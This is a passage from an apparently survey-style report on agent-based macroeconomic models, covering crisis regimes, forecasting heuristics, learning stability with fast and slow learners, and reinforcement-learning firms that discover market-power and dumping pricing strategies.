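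The recurrent crises arise because firms' debts build up at the same time. In this regime, firms employ slightly too many people and lose money on average, so they all drift towards the debt limit. The most indebted fail first. Households bear most of the cost and spend less, which pushes more firms over the limit. Most of the firms then restart with cash at about the same time, so their debts grow together again until the next wave. These waves occur without outside shocks or parameter changes during the run. They stop if healthy firms, instead of households, take on the debts in about a fifth of the failures.

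Gualdi and colleagues also tested a rescue measure in which a simulated central bank raised the debt limit from 2 to 10 times the wage bill whenever unemployment passed 10%. Crises became milder but more frequent.

A test that samples only a few settings can easily miss the boundaries between regimes. Someone who ran the first model at interest rates of 1%, 1.5% and 2% would find a healthy economy each time and no sign of the collapse at 2.1%. The risk of missing a boundary is greater when the test replaces some of the agents, because the replacements may change the hiring ratio itself. AI-run firms that hire slightly more slowly than the firms they replace might be harmless in an economy far from a boundary but cause a collapse in one close to it. Gualdi and colleagues recommend finding the regimes and their boundaries before doing anything else with a model. A test of new agents could then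 measure how far those agents move the boundaries.

Short simulations can also be misleading. At interest rates between 2.1% and 3.1%, the economy collapses so slowly that it had not fully settled after 50,000 periods. If a period is a quarter of a year, as Gualdi and colleagues suggest, that is 12,500 years. Even a healthy economy with flexible wages needs about 200 periods, or 50 years, to settle. They concede that real firms would change their rules long before then, so a simulation's final state may be a poor guide to a real economy, and the path to that state may matter more.

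### More sophisticated forecasts

Trouble in these economies often starts with a wrong guess about demand, so better forecasting might make them steadier. *Rational Heuristics?* (Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues, 2020) tested more sophisticated forecasting in a descendant of the "Schumpeter Meeting Keynes" models. The simulated economy has 50 machine makers, 200 consumer-goods firms, ten banks, a government and a central bank, and it grows because the machine makers keep inventing better machines. The consumer-goods firms forecast demand for their goods, then decide how much to produce and whether to invest.

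In the baseline, firms are naive and expect last period's demand again. The alternatives are versions of the rules that people seemed to use in the laboratory asset markets. Take a firm whose demand has just risen from 100 to 110:

- The naive forecast is 110.
- Adaptive firms correct 65% of their last error, so a firm that had forecast 100 now forecasts 106.5.
- The weak trend rule adds 40% of the last change and gives 114. The strong trend rule adds 130% of it and gives 123.
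- The anchor rule averages the growth of the firm's own demand with that of the whole economy. If the economy grew by 2%, the forecast is 116.6.

In another version, firms switch between these five rules based on how accurate each rule's forecasts have been. In the most elaborate version, firms start out adaptive. Once they have enough data, each firm uses recursive least squares to keep re-estimating, from its own record, how much of its last forecast error to correct.

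Under the naive rule, the economy grows by 3.0% a period and has 4.7% unemployment. The chance of a crisis, which Dosi and colleagues define as a fall in output of more than 3%, is 6.6%. The table gives the other results as multiples of the naive ones, averaged over 50 runs. A dash means the difference is not statistically significant.

| Rule | Growth | Volatility of output | Unemployment | Crises | Squared forecast error |
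|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | – | 0.86 | – | 0.61 | – |
| Weak trend | – | – | 0.69 | – | 1.84 |
| Strong trend | 0.97 | 2.88 | 2.34 | 3.08 | 7.73 |
| Anchor | – | 1.56 | – | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Switching | – | – | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.77 |
| Re-estimating | 0.96 | 1.24 | 4.55 | 1.62 | 7.53 |

The forecasting rule that firms use hardly affects long-run growth, but it does affect how often crises occur. Re-estimation looks like the most rational method but is among the worst, raising unemployment to about 21%. Firms that use it have squared errors about eight times those of firms in the same economy that still follow the fixed rule, and firms with longer records do worse than firms with shorter ones. Dosi and colleagues attribute this to constant innovation, which makes old data misleading, and to fitting a straight line to an economy that isn't linear. When they let firms use whichever of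 the two methods had the smaller error in the previous period, the share of firms that re-estimate fell from 79% to 31%, unemployment fell by more than 80%, and crises fell by more than 70%.

Most of the elaborate rules forecast worse than the naive one, so this experiment tests sophistication more than accuracy. But it does show that an economy can be more stable without its firms forecasting more accurately. Firms that switch between rules make much larger errors than naive firms, yet their economy has 60% less unemployment and fewer crises. Adaptive firms are about as accurate as naive ones, and their economy has 39% fewer crises.

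Cycles arise partly because firms act on their forecasts, and their actions change demand. When demand rises by 10, a firm that follows the strong trend rule prepares for a further rise of 13. It hires people and orders machines, and the wages it pays add to demand for other firms' goods. In a downturn, the same rule makes it cut too much. Even a firm that correctly forecasts a recession and cancels its investment to protect itself makes the recession deeper.

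It also matters how much firms err in the same direction. If 100 firms of equal size each miss by 10% in random directions, their combined production plans miss by only about 1%. If they all miss by 3% in the same direction, the combined plans miss by 3%, although each firm is more accurate. This may partly explain why the economy of switching firms does well, since no single rule comes to dominate it. Dosi and colleagues offer another possible reason, which goes back to the economist Frank Knight: over-optimistic firms invest more than they otherwise would, which benefits the rest of the economy.

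The re-estimating firms used a fairly basic statistical method. Dosi and colleagues leave open whether more flexible methods would do better, so their result doesn't settle how firms run by neural networks would affect such an economy.

### Too many free choices?

The objection that modellers have too many free choices applies to these economies too. Gualdi and colleagues count about ten or more parameters in even the simplest ones. In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) add that hand-written rules are hard to design and justify. This is one reason they let some firms in the Assenza economy learn their own rules. Assenza and colleagues can cite surveys of managers to support the rule that a firm changes its price or its production but not both, but no comparable evidence supports setting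 the production adjustment at exactly 90%.

The main reply is that a good model has to match many facts at once. Dosi and colleagues list 17 regularities that their family of models reproduces. In the model, as in real data, investment varies more than output, output growth has more extreme values than a bell curve would predict, a few firms grow very large while most stay small, and bankruptcies rise in recessions. All the firms start with the same size and productivity, so the differences between them arise during the run. The Assenza economy also comes fairly close to US data on several measures. The standard deviation of its output around trend is 1.4, against 1.7 in the United States, although its investment varies about twice as much as US investment.

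As with the asset-market models, though, more than one model can match the facts. Dosi and colleagues report that the 17 regularities hold under both the naive rule and the alternative rules of thumb, yet crises are five times as frequent under the strong trend rule as under the adaptive one.

Gualdi and colleagues answer the criticism differently, by showing that most of the parameters do not matter much. Seven of the nine in Mark 0 move the boundaries between regimes but do not create or remove the main regimes, except that the crisis regime disappears under some settings. When they added flexible wages, inflation and deflation appeared, but the four regimes remained. A finding that a regime exists is therefore more trustworthy than a finding about exactly where it begins.

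Central banks have found the models useful despite these weaknesses. Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, document growing use over the past decade. The programme of the *ABM4Policy Workshop* includes a detailed model of the Hungarian housing market, built at Hungary's central bank, and a study of liquidity shocks to banks and other financial firms, whose lead presenter is from the European Central Bank. The uses can be narrow, however. Plassard found that the Bank of England used agent-based models only to inform macroprudential policy, which aims to protect the financial system as a whole, and not to set interest rates. In a later version of their survey, Borsos and colleagues say the models complement central banks' other tools effectively but could be improved substantially.

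## When do agents with different learning rules settle down together?

In the model economy of Dosi and colleagues, some firms re-estimated their forecasting rule using sales figures that their own hiring and investment had helped to produce. Anyone who learns about a market while trading in it has the same problem, because the market changes as people learn. Economists use the theory of adaptive learning to work out when this process leads to beliefs that match what happens.

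In this theory, agents hold a perceived law of motion, which is a belief about how prices behave, and keep re-estimating it from new data. They act on their forecasts, and their combined actions create the actual law of motion, which is how prices really behave. Under rational expectations the two are the same. The simplest case has one price:

price = μ + α × (average forecast)

The number α measures the feedback from forecasts to the price, and μ stands for everything else. Muth's wheat market with a supply-to-demand ratio of 1.2 has an α of −1.2, which is negative feedback. The laboratory asset market has an α of 1/1.05, which is positive feedback.

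If everybody believes that the price averages a, it will in fact average μ + αa. The belief is correct only at a = μ/(1 − α). Expectational stability, or E-stability, asks whether beliefs reach this point if they move gradually towards the results they produce:

rate of change of a = (μ + αa) − a

Beliefs converge if α is below 1. Evans and Honkapohja showed that this condition is closely connected to whether people who learn by least squares (the standard method of fitting a line to data) end up with rational expectations, as Chen, Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model*.

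Even strong negative feedback passes the test. Suppose α is −2 and farmers forecast the average of all past prices. Measured from equilibrium, a first forecast of 10 gives a price of −20. The next forecast is −20 and the price 40. The average is now 10, so the price is −20 again, and the average of the three prices is zero. The farmers have found the equilibrium. Moll writes this rule as an update:

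new forecast = old forecast + (1/t) × (latest price − old forecast)

The fraction 1/t, called the gain, shrinks as data accumulate. It must shrink slowly enough for learners to correct a bad initial estimate, but fast enough for random errors to cancel out. The E-stability condition applies to learners of this kind, who react less and less to each new price.

### Mixing fast and slow learners

Suppose the gain stays constant, so that each farmer always adjusts the forecast by the same fraction γ of the last error (this γ is not the supply slope in Muth's model). Fast learners have a gain of 1, so they are the naive farmers who expect the last price again. Slow learners have a gain of 0.1. The table shows prices, measured from equilibrium, when α is −2 and everybody's first forecast is 10.

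| Share of fast learners | Price in periods 1 to 5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20, −14, −9.8, −6.9, −4.8 | Converges |
| 40% | −20, 7.6, −14.6, 5.8, −10.6 | Converges |
| 60% | −20, 18.4, −28.6, 30.7, −42.6 | Diverges |
| 100% | −20, 40, −80, 160, −320 | Diverges |

At the border between the two outcomes, the price p changes sign every period but keeps its size. Each forecast f must then turn into −f after one update, so −f = f + γ(p − f), which gives f = −γp/(2 − γ). Putting these forecasts into the price equation gives the border:

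1 = −α × (sum over types of wγ/(2 − γ))

Here w is each type's share of the population. A fast learner contributes 1 to the sum and a slow learner 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053. If fast learners have a share s, the stability limit is where 2 × (s + 0.053 × (1 − s)) = 1, so the market is stable as long as fast learners make up less than about 47% of the population.

The slow learners steady the market by not reacting much. They know nothing about the equilibrium, but they steady the market almost as well as farmers who know it and never change their forecast. With those farmers, the border would be 50%.

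The average gain poorly predicts whether a mixture is stable. A population that is half fast and half slow has an average gain of 0.55. If every farmer had that gain, the deviation would be multiplied by 1 − 3 × 0.55 = −0.65 each period and fade quickly, but the mixture diverges. The term γ/(2 − γ) rises increasingly steeply as γ grows, so at a given average gain, spreading the gains out makes this market less stable. A researcher who measured how fast each AI agent adapts and then simulated one average agent would wrongly conclude that the market was stable.

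### Why averaging does not make a bubble

Learners like these can't produce a bubble in the laboratory asset market, whatever their mix of gains. Each one moves its forecast part of the way towards the latest price, and the price is always closer to the fundamental value of 60 than the average forecast is. The largest forecast error therefore keeps shrinking.

The market is E-stable, but the gap between forecasts and fundamental value may shrink extremely slowly. If all agents have a gain of 1, the gap halves in about 14 periods, and with a gain of 0.1 this takes about 145. If they instead average all past prices, 81% of the original gap remains after 50 periods, the length of the experiment, and halving it takes more than a million periods.

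A bubble requires people to extrapolate. If they forecast the last price plus b times the last price change, the market becomes unstable when b exceeds 1.05. Starting from prices of 61 and 62, the weak trend rule from the previous section (b = 0.4) gives 62.3, 62.3, 62.2 and 62.0, and the price drifts back to 60. The strong rule (b = 1.3) gives 63.1, 64.4, 65.8 and 67.2, and the price then swings more and more widely around 60.

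In a mixture of strong trend followers and naive forecasters, the border between stability and instability is at a trend-following share of 1.05/1.3, or about 81%. The average value of b determines stability here because all agents apply their rules to the same two past prices. The farmers' average gain did not determine stability because each type also used its own previous forecast, and these forecasts differed between types.

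### What the theorems guarantee

In these examples every agent's forecast affects the price in the same way. In *Learning Stability in Economies with Heterogenous Agents*, Honkapohja and Mitra (2004) also allowed for agents who respond differently to the same forecast. Let A₁ be the effect on the price when all type 1 agents raise their forecast by 1, and A₂ the same effect for type 2. Gains shrink over time, as E-stability assumes, but one type's gain may stay larger than the other's by a constant factor.

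If the two types differ only in their first guesses and eventually adapt at the same speed, convergence depends only on the total A₁ + A₂, and the economy converges exactly when a population with one shared learning rule would. This makes sense because agents who correct the same fraction of their errors towards the same price gradually come to agree.

The result no longer holds if the types keep adapting at different speeds or use different statistical methods. Giannitsarou (2003), in *Heterogeneous Learning*, had already concluded that, in general, stability under one common learning rule doesn't imply stability under several, even when agents are alike in every other way. Honkapohja and Mitra found two cases with a single price in which it does carry over:

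- All types push the price in the same direction when their forecasts rise, and the combined effect is below 1. This holds for any number of types.
- There are only two types, and the economy would be E-stable with both of them or with either one alone.

Both cases also require the economy to pass the same test when the effects are multiplied by the persistence of outside shocks.

Trouble can start when one type pushes the price up and another pulls it down. Take A₁ = 1.5 and A₂ = −1. The total is 0.5, so the economy is E-stable, but type 1 alone would not be, since its forecasts move the price by more than the forecasts themselves. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the speeds at which the types adapt, beliefs follow

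rate of change of a₁ = δ₁ × (1.5a₁ − a₂ − a₁)

rate of change of a₂ = δ₂ × (1.5a₁ − a₂ − a₂)

These settle only if 0.5δ₁ is less than 2δ₂, so type 1 must adapt less than four times as fast as type 2. Otherwise type 2 adapts too slowly to restrain the market. Replacing some agents with faster learners could therefore destabilise this economy even if the new agents had the same goals and responded to forecasts in the same way as the old ones.

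Honkapohja and Mitra found a similar effect in a standard model of monetary policy, where the public's learning is destabilising and the central bank has to offset it. When the bank can use the public's forecasts, its interest-rate rule works as long as it doesn't adjust rates too strongly. When the bank relies on its own forecasts and learns differently from the public, adjusting rates too weakly can also cause instability.

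It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Giannitsarou (2001), in *Stability Analysis of Heterogeneous Learning in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, applied the theory to various economic models and concluded that, in most of them, the usual condition for a single learning rule still correctly determines stability near equilibrium. *Learnability of Heterogeneous Misspecification Equilibrium* (2010) studies agents who each leave different variables out of their forecasting model. Their economy converges to a different equilibrium, and does so under looser conditions than an economy in which everybody uses the same, correct model. Kolyuzhnov (2008), in *Economic Dynamics Under Heterogeneous Learning*, looked for conditions that guarantee stability at any combination of learning speeds, which would be most useful to a tester who can't measure those speeds.

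None of these guarantees covers the fast and slow farmers, because their gains are constant. With shrinking gains, any mixture of these farmers would converge, since they all push the price in the same direction and α is far below 1. With constant gains, the market diverges once fast learners make up more than 47% of the farmers.

### When the agents are playing a game

A market with one price is easy to learn about because everyone forecasts the same number. Firms that compete for customers, or traders who try to outguess each other, have to learn about other agents who are learning about them, and each agent's best choice may depend on a different set of rivals and partners.

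Agents can still settle down together in some games of this kind. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies*, studied players who don't know the game's payoffs, use a shared source of information such as a navigation app, and change their strategies at different speeds. Their strategies converge in potential games, where a single quantity rises whenever a player makes a change that benefits them, and in games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out bad moves. But the players may settle on the wrong outcome, because they never see what would have happened under strategies they stopped trying.

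In more complicated games, learning may never settle. In 2013, Galla and Farmer studied two players who each had many possible moves and learned from the payoffs. According to *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud, 2024), the players' strategies could keep changing chaotically forever when their interests conflicted. The 2024 paper extends the question to many players with only two choices each, such as firms that can raise or cut production.

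In their game, every agent's choice affects every other agent's reward, by an amount drawn at random. Some pairs help each other, like a supplier and its customer. Others harm each other, and in some pairs one gains from what hurts the other. Agents use a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one keeps a score for how much better "up" has paid than "down" and updates it with a constant gain:

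new score = (1 − gain) × old score + gain × latest reward for "up"

The agent then usually picks the better-scoring choice, with an intensity of choice β like that of Brock and Hommes's traders.

Two agents can cycle forever even when their learning rules and payoffs stay fixed. Suppose two firms, A and B, both have a gain of 1 and always pick the better-scoring choice. A does best by matching B's choice, and B does best by doing the opposite of A. If both start at "up", A stays up and B goes down. A then follows B down, B goes back up, and A follows again. After four steps, both are back at "up" and the cycle repeats.

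Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that, with many agents, the outcome depends mainly on memory and on whether relationships are reciprocal. A small gain, which gives agents a long memory, helps them settle, while overreacting to recent rewards leads to cycles or chaos. When relationships are mostly reciprocal, agents can reach an equilibrium with fairly high rewards, though clearly lower than in the best possible one. Tiny details determine which of the enormous number of such equilibria they reach, so nobody can predict who will do well. When enough relationships are one-sided, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose at random, but the agents instead hold strong views about what to do and keep changing them. Some randomness in their choices can improve the collective result, presumably because it keeps the group from getting stuck.

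When many agents learn at once, each agent's surroundings can therefore keep changing without any outside shock, because the others are learning. A policy that once did well may do badly after the other agents have changed. A period without visible change is also weak evidence of stability, because the simulated world can look static for a very long time and then change.

It's less clear how much of this applies to real economies. Garnier-Brun and colleagues let every agent interact with every other at random. They concede that a sparser network would be more realistic, but expect it to behave similarly. Markets with a common price seem much easier to learn, as in the example of the farmers. The danger is probably greatest where AI agents deal with particular rivals and partners, as firms in a supply chain do.

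### Moll's case against rational expectations

If learning can take a million periods or never finish, it is hard to justify assuming that everybody already has rational expectations. Moll argues that the assumption is especially implausible in models with many different households, where predicting next year's mortgage rate means forecasting the distribution of wealth across the population.

Today's prices aren't enough for such a forecast, because two economies can have the same wage and interest rate today but different distributions of wealth, and therefore different prices tomorrow. On a computer, the distribution might be a list of 100,000 numbers, compared with two for the prices. Mathematicians call the resulting equation the "Monster equation." Moll asks how ordinary households could be solving a problem that economists' best computers can't. He also blames the assumption that households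 solve it for these models' trouble with financial crises.

The usual defence of rational expectations is that people learn, so in the long run they behave as if they had them. Moll accepts that this can happen in simple models such as Muth's, but points out that the proofs concern an infinitely long run and often need strong assumptions. Another defence is that households can simplify the problem by forecasting only average wealth, as in Krusell and Smith's method. Moll knows of no evidence that people forecast interest rates this way.

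The hardest objection to answer comes from the economist Thomas Sargent, who noted that there is only one way to be correct and infinitely many ways to be wrong. Moll responds that any replacement for rational expectations must make the model easier to solve, fit the evidence on what people expect, and let beliefs change when the economy or government policy changes. The first requirement rules out several popular theories of biased forecasting, because they start from the rational forecast and distort it, so the modeler still has to calculate it.

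Moll considers four alternatives:

- Economists can put people's survey answers into the model as their forecasts. This fits the evidence by design, but a new government policy would require a new survey.
- Households can learn by least squares. Their estimates then change over time, which can generate booms. Moll cites a model by Jacobson that uses a simple version to study the American housing boom of the 2000s.
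- Households can use reinforcement learning, which needs no explicit forecast. Moll suspects that this would bring them too close to rational expectations to match real people.
- Households can use simple rules of thumb that are roughly right on average.

Moll and three co-authors have since tried reinforcement learning. In *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), households base their decisions on current prices and ignore the distribution of wealth. The method took about 75 seconds to solve a model that no team had solved in an earlier comparison of solution methods. In the Krusell–Smith economy, the results closely matched those under rational expectations, and letting households use past prices as well made little difference.

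This partly supports both sides. As Moll argued, households don't need to solve the Monster equation, but in this economy they end up behaving much as if they had. But the Krusell–Smith economy is an easy case because average wealth alone describes it well. Yang and colleagues have not yet applied the method to financial crises, where the difference should matter most, and they say their households are not a realistic model of how people learn.

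In some models, only less rational agents can reach an equilibrium. Ascari, Mavroeidis and McClung (2023), in *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound*, studied an economy whose central bank can't cut interest rates below zero. If bad shocks are large or persistent enough, no rational-expectations equilibrium exists. Agents who use an overly simple forecasting model can still settle on beliefs that their experience confirms, but agents who try to learn the full dynamics can send the economy into a deflationary spiral.

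### What changes with neural networks

An AI agent that learns with a neural network breaks several assumptions behind these results. The convergence theorems assume that the gain shrinks towards zero. If developers keep training the network with a fixed step size, it keeps reacting to new data, as the constant-gain farmers do. If they stop training it, its gain is zero, but its learned policy may still extrapolate recent prices, which was enough to destabilise the asset market.

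The theorems also allow learning speeds to vary at random, but not in response to events. Many training methods adjust their step size based on recent errors, so a volatile market could change many agents' learning speeds at once. Reinforcement learners also try random actions to find out which ones earn high rewards, and these experiments move the prices that other agents learn from.

Adaptive learners know the form of the equation they are estimating and have to learn only its coefficients. A neural network can represent almost any relationship and needn't contain an explicit forecast, so there may be no perceived law of motion on which to test E-stability. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the household in a model with a central bank and a government that taxes and borrows. Adaptive learners find the equilibrium in this model only when exactly one of two conditions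 holds: the central bank raises interest rates by more than any rise in inflation, or the government raises taxes too little to keep its debt under control. The network learned the equilibrium in all four combinations, including some where standard theory classes it as explosive. Chen and colleagues conclude that the economy could end up in more states than economists had thought. Failing the E-stability test therefore doesn't rule out an equilibrium for agents of this kind.

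But their model has only one household, so it can't show what happens when several networks learn from each other. Yang and colleagues model many households, but each is too small to affect prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the training method also makes these households treat prices as given. A large AI-run firm or fund, however, could learn that its own orders move the price and exploit this, which would put it in a game with the other large agents.

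## What happens to a simulated economy when some firms learn by reinforcement?

A firm that learns from its own profits can discover that its prices affect other firms' sales and take advantage of this. To study how such firms affect a whole economy, Brusatin and colleagues added them to Assenza and colleagues' model. Their version has 1,000 workers, 100 consumer-goods firms, 20 machine makers and one bank. Between 1 and 20 of the consumer-goods firms learn by reinforcement, while all other agents follow the original model's rules.

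Brusatin and colleagues call the learners "fully rational", meaning only that these firms try to maximise profit. The learners don't know how the economy works and observe no more than the rule-following firms do.

### How a firm learns to set its price

At the end of each period, a learner observes how far its price was from the average price and how far its production was from the demand for its goods, both as approximate percentages. Its state is these two figures, each rounded to the nearest point on a fixed grid. Its action is a percentage change in both its price and its planned production, whereas a rule-following firm can change only one of the two at a time. Its reward is its inflation-adjusted profit after wages, investment, debt payments and dividends, or −100 if it goes bankrupt.

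The learning method is Q-learning. The firm keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. An entry in the table, called Q, estimates the total future profit from taking that action in that state and then choosing the best actions from there on. Each period's delay reduces the weight of a profit by 5%, so a profit 14 periods away counts about half as much as one today. All entries start at zero, and after each period the firm updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

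new Q = 0.9 × old Q + 0.1 × (reward + 0.95 × best Q in the next state)

Suppose a bakery cuts its price by 5%, and the entry for doing this in its current state is 40. It makes a profit of 6 and reaches a state whose best entry is 50. The sum in brackets is 6 + 47.5 = 53.5, so the new entry is 36 + 5.35 = 41.35. Now suppose the price cut bankrupts the bakery instead, and the best entry in its next state is 20. The sum is −100 + 19 = −81, so the entry drops to 36 − 8.1 = 27.9, a change about nine times as large as the increase in the first case.

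The weight of 0.1 is a constant gain, like that of the fast and slow farmers in the previous section.

Training lasts for 100 episodes. In each one, the economy first runs for 300 periods with only rule-following firms, and then the learners control their firms for 5,000 periods. They choose every action at random in the first episode. The share of random actions then falls by a tenth each episode until it reaches 1% in the 45th. Each learner gets 500,000 periods of practice, or 125,000 years if a period is a quarter. Brusatin and colleagues then switch off learning and random actions, and measure the results over 20 test episodes.

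During training, the learning firms either all use and update one shared table, or each has its own. Trained firms that share a table always do the same thing in the same state, while firms with separate tables can develop different policies.

### Three ways to make money

What a single learner does depends on how many shops each consumer visits, because consumers who visit more shops can compare more prices.

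When consumers visit only two shops, the learner produces very little and charges an extremely high price, which Brusatin and colleagues call the market power strategy. It works because shops run out of goods. A shop that charges far more than the rest can sell only to people who find their other shops empty. Suppose 1,000 consumers each visit two of 100 shops, and every shop except the expensive one is sold out half the time. Then 20 consumers come to the expensive shop, and about 10 of them find their other shop empty. If they each visit five shops, 50 come, but only about 3 find the other four all empty.

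When consumers each visit about three shops, the learner abruptly switches to a strategy that Brusatin and colleagues call dumping, in which it produces as much as it can sell and keeps its price just below its competitors' prices. If consumers each visit five shops, the cheapest shop gets the first chance to sell to all 50 workers who come in, while the average shop gets only 10 workers' worth of business. One learner among 100 firms can therefore grow to several times the normal size.

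Brusatin and colleagues also trained several learners with a shared table, keeping the number of shops per consumer at five. Two learners still dump, but three or more produce moderate amounts and charge about the market price. This resembles perfect competition, in which no firm can influence the price. The learners' average profit drops sharply when a third joins and then declines slowly as more are added, though they still earn more than the rule-following firms.

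With separate tables, the learners divide into groups:

| Learners among 100 firms | One shared table | Separate tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Dumping | Dumping |
| 3 | Near-perfect competition | All three dump |
| From 4 | Near-perfect competition | Some dump, others charge the market price |
| From 15 | Near-perfect competition | Some dump, some charge the market price, some charge very high prices |

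Learners with separate tables earn more in total than the same number sharing one table, even though those with separate tables can't communicate. Brusatin and colleagues explain that a few firms can keep dumping profitably when it would be unprofitable for all of them to do so. With separate tables, some firms can dump while others don't, but firms that share a table have great difficulty splitting up this way.

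Brusatin and colleagues also describe near-perfect competition as the only viable strategy when many learners compete. Their own results don't support this, because some learners with separate tables still dump when there are 20 of them. Direct rivalry between learners doesn't seem to explain why firms that share a table stop dumping when there are three of them. If consumers pick five shops at random, only about 8% of those who visit one of the three learners also visit another. Three firms in the same economy keep dumping if each has its own table, so the training method must partly explain the change of strategy.

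The two methods also provide different amounts of practice. With 20 learners, a shared table receives 10 million updates, while each separate table receives half a million. Brusatin and colleagues found 100 episodes more than enough for the learners to converge in every case, so the extra practice probably isn't the main reason for the difference in results.

### More output, but not always more stability

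Brusatin and colleagues report the whole economy's average output and its standard deviation over the last 1,000 periods, with each consumer visiting five shops. Average output is higher than in the original economy for any number of learners and with either kind of table, but it doesn't rise with every additional learner. It is highest with 7, 10 and 15 learners that share a table, and lower with 20.

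Volatility depends on which strategy the learners adopt. When they share a table, volatility is above its original level while one or two learners are dumping. It falls below that level when a third learner joins and they all start charging the market price. Volatility is consistently higher when the learners have separate tables, because some continue to dump. It also declines as the number of learners grows, but more gradually.

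One firm in a hundred can make total output more volatile. Brusatin and colleagues attribute this to bankruptcies among the rule-following firms. When a dumper takes their customers, these firms are left with unsold goods and growing debts, and some fail. The failures can spread through the bank to other firms, as they do in the original Assenza economy. The dumper stays in business, having learned to avoid the penalty of −100. Someone monitoring only the AI-run firms would see that they were profitable and solvent, but not that they were destabilising the rest of the economy.

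The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Volatility drops and dumping stops at the same number of learners, which is consistent with the explanation. In one simulation, a rule-following firm competing with a dumper sometimes loses all its sales and takes a while to recover. But rule-following firms also go bankrupt in the original economy, and Brusatin and colleagues don't report how much more often they fail when a learner is dumping.

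The finding that output always rises also has a narrow basis, because Brusatin and colleagues report total output only for the economy with five shops per consumer. In the economy with two shops per consumer, a lone learner profits by producing very little. If many firms did the same, total output could well fall.

In one test, households' propensity to consume suddenly rose by 30%, an outside shock to the five-shop economy. With seven learners, consumption returned to normal faster than in the original economy and prices rose less. The effect was strongest when the learners shared a table.

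*Emergent Strategic Behaviour in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model with Reinforcement Learning* (Delli Gatti, Coletta and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, finds the same three strategies, although it calls dumping "predatory pricing." It concludes that increasing the share of learners raises output and volatility over some ranges and lowers each over others. An experiment with two learners would suggest that they destabilise the economy and one with ten that they steady it, so results for one number of learners can't be linearly extrapolated to another.

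Delli Gatti and colleagues also offer a theory of why the learners change strategy. In their model, the most profitable way to set prices depends on how intensely learners compete with rule-following firms. This is probably because dumping is profitable against competitors that respond badly to being undercut, and fewer of these remain as learners replace rule-following firms.

### The tested firms have stopped learning

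No firm learns during the test episodes. The learners look up their actions in finished tables, and the other firms follow the same rule as before. The experiment therefore shows how fixed policies coexist, but not what would happen if the firms kept learning.

For some software this is a realistic test. A developer might train a pricing program, sell it and never change it. But a firm whose profits fell would want its program retrained, and by then its competitors might have retrained theirs too. Managers who kept losing customers to a dumper would try something new, and dumping might then stop being profitable. The rule-following firms in the model never change their rules, even after repeated bankruptcies.

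The Bank of England's monetary model shows that even a lone learner may not stay at an equilibrium it has found. In that model, Chen and colleagues' neural-network household learned the equilibrium under all four combinations of monetary and fiscal policy, but this result depended on a rule for when to stop.

Without the rule, Chen and colleagues tried only one of the four combinations, and adaptive learners can master that one too. The household reached the equilibrium after about 750,000 steps, then drifted away and had not returned by step 1,500,000. When they extended the training to 10 million steps, it moved around the equilibrium in long cycles. They think this happens because the household keeps adjusting its choices to improve and can't detect that it has reached the equilibrium. A memory 40 times as large made no real difference. The experiment can't show how far the household would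 have strayed, because they confined its choices to within about 1% of the equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues then made the equilibrium absorbing. Once one of the household's choices came within 0.01% of its equilibrium value, they fixed it at that value, and learning ended when all the choices were fixed. Under this rule the household converged in all four cases. But the researchers had to know the equilibrium to apply the rule, and a real household or an AI-run firm would have no one to do this for it.

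They also adjusted the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes at each step. They started from the software's default and kept dividing it by ten until the household converged, which happened at one ten-thousandth of the default. The rate then shrank further during training, much like the gain in the convergence theorems. Since only one household was learning, no competitor could have pushed it away from the equilibrium.

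### Using reinforcement learning to find an equilibrium

Chen and colleagues had good reason to stop the learning, because they wanted to know whether a learner could find the equilibrium. Economists who use reinforcement learning to solve their models likewise choose training methods that help the learning converge.

Training all the agents at once can shut down a simulated economy. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates 100 people who work and shop, 10 firms that set prices and wages, and a government that sets taxes, all of them learning. Nothing in the model forces supply to match demand. Early in training, a firm that experiments with very high prices can leave consumers unable to buy anything, which gives them little reason to work. Once they stop working and buying, changing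 prices may not affect a firm's sales, so the firm can't learn which prices work better and the economy stays shut down.

Curry and colleagues prevented most of these collapses by training the agents in stages. Consumers learned first, with prices, wages and taxes fixed. Firms then chose prices and wages at random from a gradually wider range, so that consumers could get used to them, before the firms began to learn too. The researchers introduced the government in the same way. They also set the penalty for working near zero at first and raised it slowly.

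Even staged training often produced an economy with little work or output unless the firms could also export. The foreign buyers in the model take a limited quantity at almost any price, so a firm that charges too much still sells something and can learn from the result. With exports, separate runs led to several quite different economies. An earlier, smaller model by Sinitskaya and Tesfatsion, in which a few consumers and firms used Q-learning, could also collapse to no production or consumption. The problem therefore isn't specific to neural networks.

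To check that a trained economy was near an equilibrium, Curry and colleagues gave one type of agent extra training while the others stayed fixed. If the extra training hardly helps, that type was already responding almost as well as it could. Over ten seeds, the extra improvement was less than 3% of the gain from the original training for consumers, 10% for firms and 1% for the government. The measured improvements are lower bounds, since a better learning method might find larger ones. The test also changes the policy of all firms or all consumers together, so it could miss a change that would benefit a single firm.

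*Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) avoids much of this trouble by having only the households learn. A formula sets wages and interest rates, so there are no firms whose experiments could shut the economy down. One neural network makes decisions for every household, but it takes each household's productivity as an input, so households can still behave differently. Gabriele and colleagues chose a single network mainly for speed, but also note that it can help to stabilise training. With one household, the method reproduces a textbook business-cycle model, and with many identical ones it reproduces the results of Krusell and Smith. They add that there is still no general proof that agents who learn independently will reach an equilibrium of this kind.

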